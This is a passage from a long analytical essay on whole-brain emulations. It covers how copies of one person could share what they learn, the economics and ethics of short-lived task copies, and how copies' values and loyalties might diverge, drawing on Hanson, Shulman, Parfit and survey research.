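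Stimulation with the donors' patterns therefore helped each recipient remember, for a few seconds, which of two levers it had just pressed. The recipient already had this information, and the stimulation did not teach it the rule of the task. The paper also does not show that the recipients later managed long waits without help. The result is still encouraging, because a pattern from one rat worked in another that was not its copy, even through a handful of electrodes. Two copies of one brain should be much more compatible.

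Links between people have used weaker signals, because researchers avoid putting electrodes into healthy brains. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) connected people in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. Two senders could see whether the falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then made the receiver see a flash of light for "turn it" and no flash for "leave it". The experimenters reversed one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 rounds, and receivers gradually learned which sender to trust. The five groups chose correctly 81% of the time on average.

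The receivers had to interpret the flashes, just as they would a tap on the shoulder. The pulses came eight seconds apart for safety, so the link carried at most one bit in that time. Ordinary speech carries information about 300 times as fast. Jiang and colleagues note that links between human brains had remained binary since the first one, and *Direct Communication Between Brains* (2021), a systematic review, reports the same limit.

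Other experiments have varied what the link connects. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had two or three monkeys steer one virtual arm together. In one version, one monkey controlled left-right movement and another controlled up-down movement. The computer combined their brain signals, which became more alike with practice, but it did not send one monkey's learning to another. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* (2020) describes an attempt to send the feel of a wide or narrow gap from one rat's brain to another's spinal cord. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) concerns a richer signal, the sound of speech, but the guinea pig served as a kind of microphone and passed on nothing it had learned.

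Decoding of brain activity has improved faster than links between brains. Zohny and Savulescu cite two systems that turn a person's brain activity into sentences at 62 and 78 words per minute. These could help someone who cannot speak, but the output is text, so another person still has to read and remember it.

### Teaching and writing

The copies could tell each other what they have learned, and two recent copies should be exceptionally good at this. Sotala traces many misunderstandings to people using the same word for different concepts, and expects copies to have fewer of them because their concepts are so similar. The negotiating copy can say that a supplier is "like our old landlord" and be understood at once. It can also leave out everything they both knew before the fork.

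The advantage fades as the copies diverge. After a year, the debugging copy uses technical terms that the negotiating copy has never heard, and each is less sure what the other still remembers. After ten years in different professions, they might understand each other about as well as close siblings do. Regular conversation would slow this but take time away from work.

Some knowledge can't be put into words. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao et al., 2014) gives the example of a surgeon or violinist, who can't tell a beginner exactly how to place and move the fingers because people have no conscious access to how they control fine movements. Copies would also need practice to learn such skills from each other, though a copy that already plays the violin could learn a new technique much faster than a beginner could.

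Even facts could be shared only as fast as the listener could retain them. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated this rate in 1986 by measuring what people remembered, rather than guessing the brain's capacity from its number of synapses. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took tests sensitive enough to detect vague memories. From their scores, Landauer calculated that they had kept about two bits per second, whatever the material.

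Speakers deliver information much faster. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) describes a study of 17 languages in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured how hard it is to guess the next syllable. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, where one bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely syllables. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to say fewer syllables per second, so they convey about 39 bits per second in nearly all the languages.

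A speaker therefore produces about twenty times as much information as a listener retains. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because the 39 bits include the exact wording, which few listeners need to remember, and many syllables that someone following the argument can predict from its meaning. But even if only a quarter of those bits carried new meaning, the speaker would still produce about five times as much as the listener retains. A faster link between two brains would not solve this problem unless the receiving brain could also store information faster.

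At two bits per second, a copy of the engineer retains 57,600 bits, or about seven kilobytes, from an eight-hour day. The nine other copies together retain 518,400 bits. If a copy learns from others no faster than from its own work, it would need 72 hours to take in that much, as long as it would need to relive their days.

Good teaching improves on this by leaving things out. An engineer who has spent a month finding one bug can explain it in ten minutes. Suppose that, on average, one hour of lessons conveys everything useful from c hours of experience. If N copies all want to keep up with one another, each must spend this fraction of its time on lessons:

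(N − 1)/(N − 1 + c)

With c = 20, ten copies would each spend 31% of their time on lessons, which is a lot but might be worth it. A hundred copies would spend 83%, and a thousand would spend 98%. Better teaching lets more copies keep up with each other, but a growing population eventually exceeds any fixed c.

One mind can therefore hold only a shrinking share of what its clan knows. Suppose the engineer was 40 at the fork and we measure knowledge in years of experience. After one year, a clan of a thousand has the original 40 years plus 1,000 new ones, and each copy has 41 of those 1,040 years. The table gives the share for clans of different sizes, assuming no two copies learn the same thing.

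| Copies in the clan | Share held by one copy after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 29% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.5% |

Real copies would overlap in what they learn, especially if they did similar jobs, so these shares are too low. Teaching would raise the shares further by concentrating on what is useful. They would still decline, and faster if the clan kept adding copies.

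When one copy fixes a bug, it can write down the solution once instead of teaching a thousand others, but each of them still has to spend time reading it. The bigger benefit is that most of them don't need to read it until they meet the same bug. A clan with good records could therefore use far more knowledge than any one member could remember.

Looking things up works only if a copy knows there is something to look for. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist whose fields may be connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. The economist could ask the physicist to explain the relevant physics, but would first need a reason to think it relevant. Sotala and Valpola offer this as an argument for joining minds, and it is probably the best one. A program that searched everyone's notes might find some of these connections, but it would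 miss whatever nobody had thought worth writing down.

### Copying the best-trained copy

An operator who needs a thousand tax accountants can train one emulation for a year and then make 999 copies of it, which is much cheaper than training a thousand separately. Hanson expects most preparation and training to work this way. The copies don't have to share the common learning with each other because it happens before they are made.

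An operator who trains several copies can pick the best. Shulman describes how an organisation could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods and test the results. It would use the best performers to build the template for the next generation and delete the others to free their hardware. Human schools can also compare teaching methods, but only on pupils who already differed, and they can't make copies of the best pupil to teach the following year.

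The gain from picking the best depends more on how much the trainees vary than on how many there are. If their test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 trainees will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 1,000 trainees to a million therefore raises the gain by only half, while doubling the spread of scores doubles it. This would explain why Hanson expects ems to want high variance among trainees but low variance among workers. A trainee who fails wastes only its own training, but a worker who fails may ruin a job.

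These figures assume that the test measures what the operator wants. If scores correlate at 0.7 with real ability, the winner's expected ability in a group of 1,000 is only about 2.3 standard deviations above average, because part of its score was luck. The operator could correct for luck by retesting the top few candidates, but correcting for something the test left out would be harder. If the winning accountant had also picked up a habit of ignoring small discrepancies, every copy would have it.

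Shulman adds that some of the improved teaching methods would work only for the mind on which the organisation tested them, while others would also work for unrelated emulations. Methods that work for everyone can spread in writing, perhaps to competitors, but the rest would benefit only the tested person's clan.

The main limitation of copying the best-trained mind is that it spreads one branch's learning and discards the rest. If all the trainees took the same course, the operator loses little, because the runners-up know mostly what the winner knows and could write down the exceptions before being ended or archived. The loss is much greater when the copies have done different jobs. For example, if the operator replaces the negotiating copy with another debugging copy, it gains a second good debugger but loses the only copy that remembers the supplier.

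To get both skills in one mind, the operator could have one copy spend two years learning them in turn, then copy it. At a thousand times human speed, this would take less than 18 hours. But the time spent learning ages the template and every copy made from it. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries, ems would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Shulman's generations would face the same limit if each began with the previous generation's most experienced mind. Eventually, the organisation would have to go back to a younger snapshot. It could keep its improved teaching methods, but the new template would have to learn the skills from scratch.

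Replacement can also reduce the total time spent reliving. The operator could have one engineer relive the other nine engineers' days, then replace everyone with copies of that engineer. This would take 72 hours of reliving, compared with 720 if all ten relived one another's days. Every engineer would then remember all ten jobs, but only one of them at first hand. The copy that returned to the supplier might well have watched the whole negotiation without taking part in it.

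## Copies made for one short task

An operator can also avoid the merging problem by ending each copy before it has learned much. A task copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", starts from a snapshot, does one short job and stops. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in a society of emulations. Spurs would save the time workers spend resting, but their clan of copies would lose most of what they learned, and the spurs would have to be willing to stop.

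### From snapshot to ending

Suppose the emulated engineer has twenty technical contracts to check. At nine in the morning, when the engineer is rested, the operator takes a snapshot and starts twenty copies. Each copy spends ten minutes reading a briefing on its contract and what to look for, an hour checking the contract, and ten minutes writing a report. At twenty past ten, the operator has twenty reports and twenty copies with nothing left to do. The original engineer can read the reports but will never remember checking the contracts.

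The operator can now end the copies, which means stopping them, deleting their states and giving their hardware to the next batch. Archiving a copy saves its state first, so that someone could restart it later. The operator could afford to do this at the end of every task. An archive would also preserve what the copy had learned, in case someone found a way to merge it.

In slow retirement, a copy keeps running at a very low speed. Hanson calls this very cheap, which is true for one copy, but the cost of retiring many hour-long copies would soon add up. Hanson thinks most ems would run at about a thousand times human speed, so an hour-long life would take 3.6 seconds. Suppose each finished copy retires to a thousandth of human speed, where it costs a millionth as much to run. If one copy finishes every 3.6 seconds, there will be a million retirees after 42 days, and together they will cost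 as much to run as the one copy still working. Each retiree would take nearly three years to experience one day. Hanson adds that slow retirees can live only as long as the society around them stays stable. So an operator who used many hour-long copies would probably archive or end most of them.

Hanson estimates that task copies cut the cost of work by a factor of two or three. Ems would make these copies at the start of a working day and end or retire them by the day's close. Many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. These figures come from economic reasoning because nobody can measure them.

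Most of the saving may come from avoiding rest. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. A long-lived worker on that schedule needs two hours of running time for every hour of work, because the operator must also run it while it sleeps and relaxes. A copy that starts rested and stops before it gets tired needs only one. Running the long-lived worker faster at night would not lower the cost of its rest.

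Shulman proposed a similar arrangement in 2010 and added a way to increase output. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start every copy from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The gain would be one-time, whereas training can keep improving from one generation of copies to the next.

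Preparing for some tasks would take longer than the peak lasts. Shulman proposes letting one copy learn the material, taking a new snapshot of it, and starting the other copies from that snapshot. The prepared copy would be somewhat tired by then, but it could sleep for a night before the operator took the snapshot, and any number of copies could then start rested.

### When a task copy pays

Neither Hanson nor Shulman gives a formula for when to use a task copy, but it is easy to write a rough one as an illustration. Let W be the hours of work in the task, B the time the copy spends on its briefing, and R the time spent writing and reading its report. L is the value of the learning that the clan loses when the copy ends, measured in hours of running time. Let p be the share of a long-lived worker's running time that is productive. The task copy pays if

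B + W + R + L < W/p

An emulation that works 12 hours a day, at an average of 80% of its best, has a productive share of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. It needs 150 minutes of running time to do what a copy at its peak does in one hour, so a task copy saves running time if it runs for less than 150 minutes in total. The table gives four examples, in minutes.

| One-hour task | Briefing | Work | Report | Lost learning | Total | Pays? |
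|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, short briefing | 10 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| Instructive work, short briefing | 10 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 170 | No |
| Routine work, long briefing | 120 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 190 | No |
| The same, with ten copies from one briefed snapshot | 12 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 82 | Yes |

A two-hour briefing takes too long to be worthwhile for one task, but it becomes worthwhile when just two copies start from the briefed snapshot, because the total time falls to 130 minutes per copy.

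The best case in the table saves only a factor of 1.9, just below Hanson's range. With no briefing, report or lost learning, the saving would be a factor of 1/p, or 2.5. To save a factor of three, a task copy would have to replace a worker who is productive for at most a third of the time it runs. That may well be realistic for people who work eight hours a day and take weekends off, but the saving would be smaller for ems who work twelve hours a day.

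At a 40% productive share, the briefing, report and lost learning together can take up to one and a half times as long as the work, which is 90 minutes for a one-hour task but only 15 for a ten-minute one. The formula doesn't apply to tasks longer than a day, because the copy would then need sleep too. Only briefing that the long-lived worker wouldn't need should count against the copy. If the contract is new to everyone, the long-lived worker also has to spend productive time reading the same background.

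Older snapshots need longer briefings, because more has happened since the operator took them. Suppose each day adds one minute of news that a copy must know. In the first example in the table, the briefing would grow from 10 to 80 minutes in 70 days, and the task copy would no longer be worth making. The operator would occasionally have to let one copy catch up and save it as the new snapshot.

The value of lost learning is the hardest part to estimate. After Bryan Caplan criticised *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib in 2016, a reader there asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished its task. An emulated chef, for example, could invent a recipe and then be switched off. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

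If one hour of experience makes a worker faster by a fraction g, and H hours of similar work lie ahead, the lost learning is worth about g × H hours. A beginner who gets 0.1% faster with each hour, with 2,000 hours of such work ahead, loses two hours' worth of learning by stopping after one. No one-hour task could justify that loss at a 40% productive share. For a veteran who gets only 0.001% faster, the loss is about one minute. Task copies therefore suit skilled people who have little left to learn from a job.

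A clan could keep some of the learning by letting one engineer live normally, with a full night's sleep, and taking a snapshot of that engineer each morning. Each day's task copies would then start with one more day of experience than the previous day's, without having to sleep themselves. As when an operator copies the best-trained worker, the clan would lose little learning if the copies all did the same kind of work, but much more if each dealt with a different supplier.

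### Work in ten-minute shifts

The cost test depends on how quickly a newcomer can take over unfinished work. The research organisation Ought ran the closest experiment with people, to find out whether a group could solve hard problems if each member saw only a small part. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how Ought had programmers work in relay between September and November 2018.

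The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes and code. The next player, who had not seen any of this work before, then continued from the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the correct answer. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

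The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours. People working alone could have solved 32 in that time, even at 90 minutes per problem. This comparison is unfair to the relay, because the players divided their time among many problems, and only 25 problems had more than five turns. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a controlled comparison, and they note that players might have improved with practice. They conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind.

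The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end. Nobody could understand both the problem and a fairly large program well enough to find it in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about a hundred-millionth.

One player described opening a ten-page document of everything the others had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it sometimes took the whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up instead of adding anything.

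Longer notes are not always better. In the discussion of their post, Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which each person could pass only limited information about using a tool to the next. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting. A task copy's briefing might have the same effect if it included the previous copy's wrong guess about a bug.

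Copies of one engineer would understand each other's notes better than the volunteers did. Living for an hour would also help a lot, because ten minutes of reading would take up a whole ten-minute turn but only a sixth of an hour. But good notes would still matter. The player quoted above compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break, when missing notes slow people down even though they did the earlier work themselves.

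Shulman's briefed snapshot would help copies that work side by side, because one copy could read the ten pages for all of them. It would help much less in a relay, where each copy also needs to know what the previous one has just discovered. The simplest remedy in a relay is to let the same copy continue until it gets tired. One engineer working for an afternoon could probably fix a bug like the one that 41 players failed to fix.

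Goldhaber and Evans report that in 2019 Ought moved on to software that divides a task into a tree of smaller tasks, each of which a person can solve without seeing the rest. Task copies would suit work that divides this way. A job covering twenty contracts divides naturally, but finding a hidden bug in one large program may not.

### Whether merging would make task copies unnecessary

In the cost test, the saving from task copies comes entirely from avoiding rest and uneven performance. If emulations never tired and always worked at their best, p would be 1, and B + W + R + L could never be less than W. An operator would then do better to let every copy keep running and learning, even if nobody could merge them.

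Instead of making twenty copies, an operator could run one engineer twenty times as fast for about the same price. That engineer could check all twenty contracts in turn and remember every one. This is often the better choice when the contracts have a lot in common. But twenty hours of checking would take the engineer about two working days, with a night's sleep in between, whereas twenty rested copies would need no sleep.

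If merging worked, task copies would still save rest, and they could then rejoin the original instead of ending. Twenty copies could start fresh, work for an hour and merge back into one engineer, who would sleep for all of them that night. The cost test would become

B + W + M < W/p

where M is the cost of merging each copy, including whatever learning the merge destroys. In the table, an instructive one-hour task did not pay because the lost learning was worth 90 minutes. If a merge cost 30 minutes, the total would fall from 170 to 100 minutes and the task copy would pay. Merging would therefore make short-lived copies suitable for more kinds of work, at least until the engineer's memory filled up.

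Some task copies would have to end even then, because they are useful only if what they learn is forgotten. Hanson suggests using them in counselling, auditing and law enforcement. For example, a copy of a police officer could search someone's private files, report any crime it found, and then end, so that nothing else it had read would get out. Hanson also describes a "safe" from which only one bit of information can come out. Suppose one em wants to convince another without revealing a secret. Each puts a copy of itself into the safe, the first copy tells the second everything, and the second answers yes or no. The second em can trust the answer because it comes from a copy of itself made minutes earlier. If that copy could merge with its original, the original would learn the secret.

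Because copies cannot merge what they learn, short-lived copies are unsuitable for jobs in which workers learn a lot, and those made for other jobs cannot rejoin the original when the task ends. Both are drawbacks, so the inability to merge does not explain why an operator would make short-lived copies.

### Whether ending a copy is death

Hanson thinks ems would regard a task copy that ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember", rather than as someone who has died. Shulman supports a similar view by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R", not personal identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both. Connectedness means direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience or an intention carried out later. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. For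 example, an old man may remember nothing from the age of five, but he remembers being thirty, and at thirty he remembered being five.

Parfit applied this to a person who divides into two. According to Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, Parfit concluded that neither resulting person would be the original, but that dividing would be about as good as ordinary survival. Division, unlike death, leaves the person with successors. So if the engineer accepts Parfit's view, the engineer has little to fear at nine o'clock, because whatever happens to the task copies, somebody will be alive that afternoon who remembers the engineer's life and carries on with the same plans.

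At twenty past ten, the task copy has eighty minutes of memories that nobody else will have after it ends. The engineer who survives shares its past up to nine o'clock but is not its successor. To make this seem less bad, Shulman borrows a comparison from Hanson's 1994 article, which suggests that replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing.

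People who have had such a night do not usually think that someone died. But the person at the party could expect to wake up the next morning, even without remembering the party. On Parfit's view, there is no deep answer to whether the task copy can expect to wake up as the engineer who stayed behind. The copy will stop, an engineer with nearly all its memories will continue, and there is no further fact about whether they are the same person. Someone who believes there is such a fact could accept the rest of this account and still think the copy is about to die.

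Whether Parfit's view justifies ending a copy depends on how long the copy has lived, and the case is strongest when its life has been short. Connectedness comes in degrees, and a copy that has lived for eighty minutes is much more closely connected to the snapshot than one that has lived for a year. Ending the year-old copy would destroy a year of friendships, skills and plans that nobody else had.

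Suppose an emulated woman, Alice, lives exactly the same life on many separate computers. The physicist Kent finds it hard to avoid the intuition that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people, and considers the stronger view that the repeats add no value. If the stronger view is right, a second life that differs only in that one patch of red briefly looks a different shade should add very little. By the same reasoning, ending one of two copies a few seconds after the fork would lose very little.

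The argument is much weaker for the copies that checked contracts. Kent assumes that the differences have no lasting effect, but each of these copies has done different work and might have gone on to live a different life. Kent also asks whether another life is worth creating, which is a different question from whether ending one is acceptable. A copy that wants to continue may have a claim to continue even if its life would add little variety to the world.

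Philosophers disagree about even the simpler cases. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. One question was about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter, and another was about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. The percentages include philosophers who only leaned towards an answer.

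| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Shulman cited the 2009 survey, in which slightly more philosophers chose survival than death for the teletransporter. The difference from the later survey's result does not prove that opinion has shifted, because the later survey covered a broader group and counted answers differently. Neither the teletransporter question nor the uploading question describes a task copy, as Shulman acknowledged about the teletransporter. Both ask whether a person survives in a successor, but a task copy that ends has no successor, only siblings. A philosopher could easily think that people survive uploading and also that ending a task copy kills someone.

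*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. It found that 73% at least leaned towards the view that an emulation would be a genuine revival of the person. The group was small and self-selected, and probably much friendlier to the idea than most people. The paper also describes a disagreement among supporters about copies. Cerullo and Wiley hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is death. Kenneth Hayworth thinks identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. When a task copy ends, the memories from before the fork persist, but those of its last hour are lost unless somebody archives them.

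If Cerullo and Wiley are right, one machine running hour-long copies without a break would cause 8,760 deaths a year at human speed, and nearly nine million at a thousand times human speed. Each copy would be a conscious adult with decades of memories, assuming emulations are conscious. Each death might be less bad than an ordinary one if it were painless and a sibling copy survived to look after the same family and finish the same projects. Even so, it would be strange to accept millions of deaths just to avoid time lost to sleep.

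An emulation could believe that being ended means dying and still agree to it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies took up her commitments. Others might agree because they thought it would do more good. An emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other, since that would make its own wishes more likely to come true.

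Most people would not need to be willing, because a few suitable volunteers could supply any number of copies. Shulman expects competition to favour these volunteers. If wages fell close to the cost of running an emulation, a clan willing to use task copies could outbid one that refused, and the unwilling clan could no longer afford its hardware. Caplan, writing on Econlib, similarly predicts that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Copies selected this way might be content to end after an hour, but that would be poor evidence that ending is harmless, because employers would have chosen them for holding that opinion.

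A volunteer may also feel differently after the fork. The engineer agrees to the plan at nine o'clock expecting to be alive that evening, and each copy then discovers that it will not be. One respondent quoted by McKenzie and colleagues argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic. That is plausible for a long-held opinion, but it is easier to be enthusiastic about emulation in general than to face one's own end in an hour. A copy that changed its mind might stall, bargain or try to escape, and the cost of guarding against this would count against task copies in the cost test.

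An operator who did not know which view was right could archive every copy instead of deleting it. Even if each copy is a separate person, archiving one would be closer to suspended animation than to killing, provided that somebody eventually restarted it. But nobody would have much economic reason to restart millions of engineers who each remembered checking one contract, and a copy that is never restarted gets no more life than a deleted one.

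## Changing loyalties and the practice of resetting copies

An operator may want to replace copies early, even when doing so saves no time on rest, because a copy's loyalties may change over years of running. It may come to care more about its colleagues than about its clan, or decide that its employer is dishonest. A reset, which replaces the copy with a fresh one from the same snapshot, would undo this change along with everything else the copy had learned. But resets cannot prevent every conflict, because two copies can be in conflict from the moment they fork.

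### Identical values, opposed interests

Suppose the engineer's strongest wish is "I want to go on living". The operator makes two copies, but after Friday there will be hardware for only one. Both copies still have the wish, but in each copy "I" refers to that copy. If the debugging copy's chance of surviving is p, the negotiating copy's is 1 − p, so anything that raises one copy's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. The copies would also conflict over a single promotion or an inheritance. They would conflict much less if the engineer's strongest wish were for a cure for malaria, since neither would care which of them found it. Bostrom's copy clans coordinate well because their members have a common goal, which being identical does not guarantee.

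Milder conflicts often resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose the operator asks each of two copies in private whether the other has been making mistakes. If both keep quiet, each gets three extra days of running time. If only one informs, the informer gets five days and the other gets none. If both inform, each gets one. A copy that cares only about its own running time does better by informing, whatever the other does, so two such copies end up with one day each instead of three.

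Suppose each copy values a day of its sibling's life at w days of its own. If the sibling keeps quiet, keeping quiet is worth 3 + 3w and informing is worth 5, so w must be at least 2/3 for keeping quiet to be as good as informing. If the sibling informs, keeping quiet is worth 5w and informing is worth 1 + w, so 1/4 is enough. To cooperate reliably in this example, the copies would have to care about each other at least two-thirds as much as about themselves.

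Selfish copies might still cooperate just after the fork because they think alike. If each expects the other to make the same choice with probability q, keeping quiet brings an average of 3q days and informing brings q + 5(1 − q), so keeping quiet is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to keep quiet, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's. The reason also weakens as the copies diverge, and it doesn't help them divide the hardware after Friday, because there is room for only one copy.

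Such a conflict is easiest to settle before the fork, when there is only one engineer, who has no reason to favour either copy. The engineer could agree that a coin toss will decide which copy continues. But the copy that loses the toss has a strong reason to break the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

### How quickly values and personality change

The other source of disloyalty is experience, and there is some evidence about this from people. Psychologists usually measure the stability of people's values with a correlation. If people are ranked by how much they care about security, for example, the correlation is 1 if their order stays exactly the same over time and 0 if the old order does not help predict the new one.

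Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and asked them seven times about nine values, including power, security and concern for others. The correlation between people's first and last answers, twelve years apart, averaged 0.44, not much lower than the 0.53 between the first two rounds, which were a year apart. If values had kept changing at the rate the first year's figure implies, the correlation would have fallen to 0.53¹², or about 0.0005. Most of the first year's shortfall must therefore be noise from people answering the same questions inconsistently.

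Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes most of this noise and suggests that the values themselves had a stability of about 0.83 over eleven years. If two copies changed independently, their values would correlate at about 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. This rough estimate suggests that copies of a middle-aged person would still want broadly similar things after a decade.

Some people change much more than others. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of people were below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their ranking. The average was 0.64 for baby-boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group. An operator who wanted steady copies would probably do better to start with a fifty-year-old than a twenty-year-old. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*,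 likewise found that the values of German adults keep developing, but more slowly than earlier in life. There is little other evidence of this kind. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that followed values across all of adulthood, one Dutch and one German.

Broad personality traits seem about as stable. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, tested 1,110 Mexican-origin adults up to six times in twelve years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80. Younger people in demanding training change faster. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of only 0.56 over six years. The students also became more agreeable by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift. If medical school caused it, a copy that trained as a doctor would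 become noticeably more agreeable than a copy that did not. But the students were also growing up, and many would probably have changed this way anyway.

Very little of a person's early personality may remain after a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compares teachers' ratings of children with ratings given 63 years later by the former pupils themselves and by others who knew them. For six characteristics, the estimates of stability ranged from −0.16 to 0.26. Some of the apparent change must come from using different raters, and a good deal of real change happens between 14 and adulthood. Still, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through 63 years in 23 days.

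None of these studies measured loyalty to a particular person or organisation, which can change overnight while a person's values stay the same. Suppose the engineer cares a lot about honesty. The negotiating copy discovers that the employer has been cheating a supplier, and turns against the employer. The debugging copy cares just as much about honesty but stays loyal because it hasn't heard about the cheating. Their answers to a questionnaire would show no difference in values. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a review of long-running studies, found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones, and loyalty to one employer is a very narrow attitude.

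### What identical twins suggest

Identical twins are the people most like copies, and they seem only slightly closer than other siblings. In *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017) asked 1,443 Spanish twins to rate, from 0 to 10, whether they would sacrifice their own life to save their twin's. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins of the same sex 7.44. That gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, less than half the gap between women and men. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for each other.

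The difference does not seem to arise just because identical twins know they are identical. Identical twins whose families had wrongly thought they were fraternal still averaged 7.86. But it is easy to promise to give up one's life in a telephone interview, and nobody can check whether the promise would be kept.

In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism* (2017), Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues asked 190 twins how much they agreed with statements like "I am one with my twin". Identical twins averaged 7.97 out of 10 and fraternal twins 7.01. Most of that gap came from brother-and-sister pairs, who averaged 6.19, while same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76. They also cite a 2010 study by McGuire, Segal and others in which identical twins reported more trust in each other than fraternal twins did.

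There is also some behavioural evidence. *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that twin type was related to how often pairs cooperated and for how long. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The lowest offer one identical twin would accept helped predict the lowest offer the other would accept, which was not true of fraternal twins. Two copies should therefore find it fairly easy to agree on a fair split, even when each wants the larger share.

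However, twins who agree about fairness may still trust different people. The University of Aberdeen's *Once bitten, twice shy* reports that when 1,264 twins rated how trustworthy faces looked in pictures, the ratings differed within pairs. The researchers concluded that personal experience plays a key part. The negotiating copy might well learn to distrust a kind of smile that the debugging copy still trusts.

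It is hard to extrapolate from twins to copies. Copies share decades of memories as well as genes, which should make them much closer than twins. But twins have usually spent those decades together, helping and forgiving each other. Two copies of the engineer have no such history when they fork, because both remember living as the same person.

### Trust in the clan and loyalty to the team

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Clans would therefore borrow money, negotiate wages and accept legal liability as a unit. This seems plausible, at least for trust that rests on knowing someone well. An engineer who once padded an expenses claim knows how tempted every copy will be to do the same, and so can predict how the copies will behave, even though they may not be friends.

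Hanson thinks clan unity would take effort to preserve, so clans would avoid having members argue or compete with each other. He also thinks copies would bond better if they seldom met, and that each social setting would usually contain only one member of a clan.

Hanson expects ems to take their clan for granted and to identify mainly with their job, team and associates. Operators would often copy whole teams together, and newly copied teams would quickly form their own cultures. Two copies of the engineer, working in two copies of the same team, could then find each other's jokes and office rules strange. Clans might advise their members based on what had worked for similar copies, but the differences between team cultures would make this advice less useful.

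*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an earlier exchange between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes, discusses whether a clan of a billion poor copies counts as one rich person or a billion poor ones. Hanson leaned towards the view that copies diverge quickly enough to be treated mostly as separate individuals, but said nobody should feel very confident about it. Hughes agreed with treating copies separately, except perhaps for those so tightly networked that they never developed separate identities. He also wondered whether a future legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

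Strong loyalty to a clan could cause an employer as much trouble as weak loyalty. An employer would ideally want copies that are loyal to the job and indifferent to their siblings, because an auditor may overlook an accountant's mistakes if both are copies of the same person. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than favouritism within families is today, and that ems would need strong policies against it.

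### Shulman's resets

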